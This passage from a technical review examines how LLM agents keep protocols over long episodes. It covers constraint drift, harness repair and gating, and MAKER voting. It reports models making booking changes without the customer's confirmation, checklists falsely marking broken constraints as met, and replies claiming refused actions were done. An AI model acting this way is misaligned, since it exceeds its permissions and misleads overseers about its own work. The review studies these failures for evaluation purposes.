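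When errors tend to occur together, more runs stay clean than if the errors were independent. This would have the opposite effect to the supposed acceleration, which Khanal and colleagues attribute to such errors. If each of two steps fails with probability *e*, the chance that both succeed is (1 − *e*)² plus the covariance of the two failures, which is positive when failures tend to occur together. The clustered agent from the first section is an extreme case.

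Agents also failed sooner on long tasks. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its short episodes before completing the first subtask, but 25% of its very long ones. This suggests that the long tasks were harder from the start, not that errors became more frequent along the way. The time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to an agent's workload. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, which may be why results in that domain hardly changed with length. Comparisons between tasks of different lengths can't separate these explanations, so *Within-task hazards of AI agents* recommends repeated runs.

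Recent models also score lower on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event has to set off the next. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness scored roughly a fifth of their scores on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score declined least in a different harness, Codex CLI. Here too, the longer sequences are different tasks, so the decline isn't a hazard rate.

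### Many commands or many states

The structure of the rules can matter as much as the length of the episode. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), models simulate a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves to another according to the action it receives. The prompt lists every rule, for example that the action "red" leads from "cat" to "desk". On each turn, the model receives an action and must report the new state in a fixed format. Many protocols have the same structure, allowing different commands in different phases.

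Two of the machines had 80 rules each. One had 40 states with two possible actions in each, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was still at 100% task accuracy after 50 turns. The other had two states with 40 actions in each, and the model's accuracy fell to about 50%. Samiei and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones. If so, a protocol with many phases and a few commands in each should be easier to follow than one with a few phases and dozens of commands in each.

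The 50% is hard to interpret because the study gives two different definitions of task accuracy: reporting the true state, and having made no mistakes so far. Guessing on a two-state machine would give the true state half the time, so under the first definition Gemini may have completely lost track of the state. Under the second, its chance of making a first mistake averaged only about 1.4% per turn.

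Turn accuracy also declined in smaller models, with each turn scored from the model's own previous state. Samiei and colleagues attribute the decline to self-conditioning, but they didn't inject errors into the history, so they can't rule out the effect of a longer context.

### Whether shortening the history helps

If a long or error-filled history causes mistakes, a harness could show the model less of it. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3-12B by keeping only the most recent turns of the running-sum task. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model lasted.

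Mittal found the opposite on the three tasks with a series of operations. In the normal version, the model saw the full history. In the compressed version, it saw only recent turns and a carried-over record of the current state. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by 36% in the normal version and by 50% in the compressed one. At these rates, if both versions started at 90% success with two steps, success at 32 steps would be 61% in the normal version and 36% in the compressed one. Mittal concludes that errors come from the number of steps rather than the length of the context, and warns against cutting the history to save money.

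Differences between the tasks can explain much of this disagreement. In the running sum, the latest total contains everything the model needs, so deleting older turns removes only distractions and old mistakes. An account-balance task requires the model to keep track of several numbers, and if one is wrong or missing in the carried-over record, it may be impossible to repair once the original operations are gone. Mittal's compressed version therefore changed the information in the context as well as its length, so it can't show that length is harmless.

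A third version put all the operations into a single prompt. Success started lower but declined at nearly the same rate as in the normal version, which suggests that the back-and-forth of a conversation wasn't the main cause either.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model behaves better with a short context than with a long one full of its own irrelevant output. It proposes summarizing the context so that the model continues as it would from a short one. This approach is consistent with both earlier results, because shortening the context should help if the summary keeps what the next step needs and hurt if it doesn't. Khanal and colleagues tested a simpler kind of memory, in which the agent writes notes that the harness adds to every prompt. On the longer tasks, the notes didn't clearly improve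 results for any of the ten models and made results worse for six.

For a strict protocol, the effect of cutting the history should depend on the type of check. The warehouse agent needs no history to write valid JSON, as long as the schema stays in the prompt. But if it loses the record of earlier moves, it may try to take crates from an empty bay, unless the harness reports the current stock. Cutting the history also removes valid messages that the model could imitate.

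### Forgetting a rule and failing to apply it

An agent that breaks a rule late in an episode may have lost track of it, or may still know it but not apply it. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduces a benchmark, DriftBench, to distinguish the two. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight hard constraints. Over six turns, the user pressed them to make the proposal more novel or add another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, so that its answer couldn't influence the original conversation.

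Every final restatement of the constraints that wasn't cut off by the length limit passed the 80% accuracy threshold, yet many of the proposals broke or stretched at least one constraint. The share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but didn't fully comply depended heavily on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, it ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Opus rated most of the failures as stretches rather than clear violations. Human raters found a clear violation in 7.7% of the single-turn proposals they checked and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

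For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of non-compliant proposals was 42% after the first turn, 79% after the second and 87% after the fifth. If models never repaired a proposal, the hazard would be 64% at turn 2 and about 14% per turn after that. Most of the increase came with the first request for changes, which doesn't look like gradual forgetting.

Asking the models to reflect on the brief after turns 2 and 4 helped some of them. The rate of knowing but not complying fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama. In a sample of 282 departures from a constraint, the models' own final checklists flagged none and marked the constraint as met in 223 cases.

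These rates can't be applied to format violations, because DriftBench measures what happens when a user's requests conflict with the rules. But the method would work for protocols too. When an agent starts breaking the format, a designer can ask a copy of it to state the format. If the copy states it correctly, forgetting is unlikely to be the cause, and a reminder may not be enough.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about reminders in *Drift No More?*. They measure how far a model's predicted words diverge from those of GPT-4.1 in the same conversation. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12% for three small or medium-sized open models. The judge's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal also rose, but neither measure is a compliance rate.

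The only direct evidence that reminders restore compliance is one worked example, in which Llama-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit on turns 2 and 3 and met it again after a reminder on turn 4. The printed replies are far shorter than their listed word counts, so the example seems abridged.

Dongre and colleagues also found that divergence levels off. That is reassuring for a conversation that can tolerate some drift, but it doesn't help much under a strict protocol, because a violation rate that levels off at 5% per turn still ends half of all episodes within 14 turns.

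## Making episodes last longer: enforcement, repair and voting

A harness can prevent or repair an agent's violations, and either can keep an unreliable model running for hundreds of turns. Studies should therefore report two survival curves, one for the model and one for the model with its harness. Model survival ends at the first reply that fails the check, even if the harness then repairs it. System survival ends only when an unrepaired violation stops the run.

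### How repair hides violations

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants ask users about preferences that will matter in later tasks. The agent may address the user only through a tool called `send_to_user`, so a plain-text reply with no tool call breaks the protocol. The harness then asks the agent to resend the message through the tool, up to three times. If one attempt works, the harness replaces the original reply in the record with the new one. If all three fail, it treats the original text as if the agent had sent it through the tool.

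This rescue recovered at least 99.0% of off-protocol messages from eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. That percentage doesn't measure how often the models broke protocol. If 10% of a model's replies are off-protocol, rescuing 99% of those replies raises its 50% horizon from 7 turns to 693. If only 1% are off-protocol, the same rescue raises the horizon from 69 turns to 6,932. In this benchmark, a format error wouldn't end either model's run, because the harness delivers even the messages it can't rescue.

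Wu and colleagues have a good reason for the rescue, because they want to measure whether agents ask useful questions, not whether they use the right tool. In a study of compliance, the same rescue would hide the violations researchers want to measure. Deleting the bad replies may also prevent later violations by reducing self-conditioning.

As with retries, researchers can compute both curves from one set of runs if the harness logs every reply before rescuing it. Prevention requires a second set of runs with the prevention turned off. Constrained decoding, for example, blocks any token that would break the format, so researchers can't tell from the logs how often the model would have written one.

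### Rewriting replies with another model

Kolasani and colleagues also tried using one model to fix another's replies. At each turn, three worker models each proposed a reply, and another model combined the proposals into a single reply for the chess harness to check. One worker was a reasoning model that often broke the protocol, and the other two were copies of GPT-4.1-mini with different sampling settings.

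| Reasoning model | Game Duration alone | Game Duration combined | Score alone | Score combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.4% | 100% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6% | 100% | 41.9% | 78.9% |

A Game Duration of 100% means that every game finished, but the metric isn't simply the share of games that finish. Gemini's gain in score may be smaller than it looks, since it scores 53.0% on its own in the full results.

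DeepSeek-R1 scored 77% in the 13 games it finished alone. The combination removed the forfeits but scored only 62.9%, so it may have lost some of the reasoning model's playing strength. The combination could also have finished games by passing on GPT-4.1-mini's commands, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting.

It is also unclear which model did the combining, because the text names GPT-4.1-mini and the results table names GPT-4.1. Playing alone, GPT-4.1 lost one of 80 games through instruction failures, while GPT-4.1-mini lost about 30% that way, so the improvement is more surprising if the smaller model did the combining.

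A repair layer can also break the protocol. When o4-mini at low reasoning effort combined the proposals, it commented on their quality instead of sending a command. Its instructions may have contributed, because they asked for a refined and comprehensive reply in British spelling, while the harness needed a bare chess command.

### Withholding illegal tools

A fixed grammar can block malformed commands, but not well-formed ones issued at the wrong time. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library from October 2026 that enforces the order of an agent's actions. The developer defines the states a conversation can be in, the tools that are legal in each state, and the states each tool can lead to. On every turn, the library offers the model only the legal tools. If the model calls another tool, the library returns an error before the tool runs. It also allows only one call at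 a time, because the first of two calls could make the second illegal.

Before an agent runs, the library checks that every state can lead to an ending, so the rules can't trap the agent. In the first live run, however, the changing list of tools led a model to treat an earlier result as unreliable, because the tool that had produced it was no longer listed. Sikaroudi then added an explanation to the prompt and a list of the currently legal actions to every tool result.

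The test used the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, where the agent must get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking. Under Concordat, the tools that make changes were available only when the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the simulated customer refused to say yes and told the agent to stop asking and make the change.

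| Model | Agent | Runs | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 128 | 29 | 112 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 128 | 0 | 105 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 50 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 50 | 0 | 22 |

Sikaroudi points out that the zeros were guaranteed, because the library and the count use the same definition of a "yes". A model that tried to break the rule on every turn would also have scored zero. The definition is also crude, since it would accept "yes, but not that one". The evidence about the models comes from the standard agent's results, which depend heavily on the customer. When customers readily agreed, Haiku made no unconfirmed changes in any of the 50 tasks.

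τ-bench's own scoring missed most of the violations. In the first of three Haiku runs under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks and still got full marks on 8 of them, because the bookings ended up as expected. Under Concordat in the same run, the model tried to make an unconfirmed change only once. Logs from an agent with restricted tools could therefore greatly underestimate how often the model would break the rule with every tool on offer.

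Haiku may have finished fewer tasks because of enforcement, although chance could explain the difference (p = 0.17). In 13 runs only the standard agent passed, and in 11 of those the Concordat agent had handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Before testing GPT-4.1, Sikaroudi added instructions to restate the change and ask again. In that test, the Concordat agent made fewer such transfers than the standard agent (7 against 11). Because the model and the instructions changed together, the test can't show which of them helped.

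### Showing, instructing or enforcing

A harness could tell the model what state the task is in instead of removing illegal options. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, September 2026) compared several ways of telling the model the state. In each 44-turn episode, the agent receives a plan, such as a purchasing project with ten steps. The user then asks for the steps out of order and changes the plan halfway through.

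The agent must perform each step once, only when asked, and only after the steps it depends on. To perform a step, it writes a line with the step's code and the current work order number, which a program checks by exact match. Six turns are designed to test the rules, for example by mentioning a finished step again without ordering a repeat. The agent worked under four conditions:

- **Transcript:** the agent sees only the plan and the conversation so far.
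- **Checklist:** the harness adds an accurate list of every step's status to each user message.
- **Directives:** the harness adds an instruction about the current request, for example that the step is already done.
- **Gate:** the harness gives the same directives and refuses to record a step that is blocked, cancelled or already done.

An episode succeeds only if the agent makes no mistakes. This is close to survival at turn 44, but skipped steps also count as mistakes. The table gives success rates for ten-step plans, with 128 episodes per cell.

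| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with thinking | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directives | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Accurate information was often not enough. In one episode, the larger model noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. A status list that the agent kept itself, with nobody verifying it, worked better than the accurate checklist (70% against 55%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state influences a model more than reading it.

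The 98% success rate with the gate is almost no evidence about the models, because a trivial program that tried to perform every step the user mentioned succeeded in 99% of episodes behind the same gate. Stronger models may not need a gate. With only the transcript, DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking succeeded in all 32 of its episodes when the plan stated that each step is performed once, and in 16 of 32 without that sentence.

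Part of the gate's lead over directives also comes from how a violation is defined. The main scoring counts an agent as performing a step even if it declines to repeat the step but quotes its code and the work order number. When Zhang and colleagues didn't count such quotations, the difference between directives and the gate was no longer statistically significant for Qwen3-235B.

#### When the gate is wrong

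The gate relies on its own record of the task and on a separate model call that matches each request to a step. When the researchers corrupted the record about twice per episode, success fell from 98% to 41%. When another model reworded the user's requests, the share of correct matches fell from 100% to about 98%, or roughly one misread request per episode. Success then fell from 100% to 78% with the gate and from 92% to 58% with directives, but did not change significantly with the transcript or the checklist. A more obedient agent is more exposed to these errors because it also follows the wrong directives.

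A gate can block an action but can't make the agent perform one. Across all the gate runs with Qwen3-235B, the agent failed to complete 68 required steps. The gate wrongly blocked 35 of them, the agent declined to perform 17, and it wrote the wrong code or work order number for the other 16.

The harness also needs to tell the agent about a refusal immediately. When it reported refusals only on the next turn, Qwen3.6-35B's replies read as if 70 of 86 refused actions had been completed. When it reported them on the same turn, this happened with none of 89.

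### MAKER: a vote on every step

A gate needs rules that separate legal actions from illegal ones. Voting can catch some wrong actions without such rules, by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied it to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

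1. The harness makes a fresh call to the model. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no other history.
2. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position in a fixed format.
3. The harness discards the reply if it breaks the format or reaches the limit of 750 tokens. Otherwise the reply counts as one vote.
4. The harness collects votes until one answer is three ahead of every other.
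5. The winning move becomes part of the solution, and the winning position goes into the next prompt.

The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025 without special training in reasoning. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

#### The voting formula

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and every wrong vote is for the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. In any sequence of votes where the right answer wins by a lead of *k*, there are *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence where the wrong answer wins, and its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times that of the original. All the sequences pair up like this, so the same ratio holds between the total chances of a wrong and a right decision. The two chances add up to 1, so the chance of a right decision is

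1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is this number raised to the power *s*. The table applies the formula to 1,048,575 steps with 99% accuracy per vote.

| Lead required | Wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.0 |
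| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

GPT-4.1-mini's error rate on short replies was on the order of 1 in 1,000. At exactly that rate, a lead of 3 votes gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. Raising the lead to 4 takes a third more votes and removes nearly all of the remaining risk. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

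#### What the result depends on

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and a few difficult steps can make it far too optimistic. If just ten of the million steps had 70% accuracy, they would limit the chance of a perfect run to 47% with a lead of 3. More voting makes the outcome worse when the right answer to a step gets only 40% of the votes and one wrong answer gets the rest. The right answer then wins 23% of the time with a lead of 3 and 16% with a lead of 4.

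In a first test, Meyerson and colleagues compared two runs over 10,000 sampled steps and found no errors in common. In the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

The full run also provides evidence against repairing malformed replies. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such steps at most. There were many more when the harness accepted long replies and corrected their formatting, and fewer when it discarded malformed ones. A broken format often meant that the model had become confused, so repairing the reply could turn a visible error into a wrong vote. A harness that tries to recover malformed replies should therefore ask for a new answer instead of only correcting the formatting.

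MAKER also needs a task already divided into small steps, each with one right answer, so the harness can compare votes exactly. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Finally, the information passed between steps must be short and complete. The position of the disks and the previous move are enough to choose the next move, but an agent negotiating with a customer may need the whole conversation.

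The system therefore survived more than a million steps, but each model call lasted only one turn, so the result doesn't show that a model can keep to a format for a million turns in one conversation. A single successful episode also gives only an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. The error rates for individual steps are much better evidence that the method would work again.

#### Why voting helped less in the running-sum task

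Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only slightly when models kept a running sum. If votes were independent, a majority of five would cut a per-turn error rate of 5% to about 0.1%, and the 50% horizon would rise from 14 turns to about 600. The slight gain suggests that the votes were often wrong on the same turns, or that the right total was rarely the most common answer.

Both are plausible in that task. The models couldn't write down any working, so a sum that a model found too hard in one vote was probably too hard for it in the others. Votes based on the same conversation also share its earlier mistakes. In MAKER, each step started with a fresh call and a simpler problem, and the model could write some working before its answer.

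For a strict protocol, voting adds little to the format check, because a program can recognize a malformed reply without comparing it with others. Voting is more useful for replies that pass the check but are wrong. If the warehouse agent occasionally wrote 21 crates instead of 12, a vote would almost always correct the error, but if the agent misread the order the same way every time, the wrong answer would win the vote.
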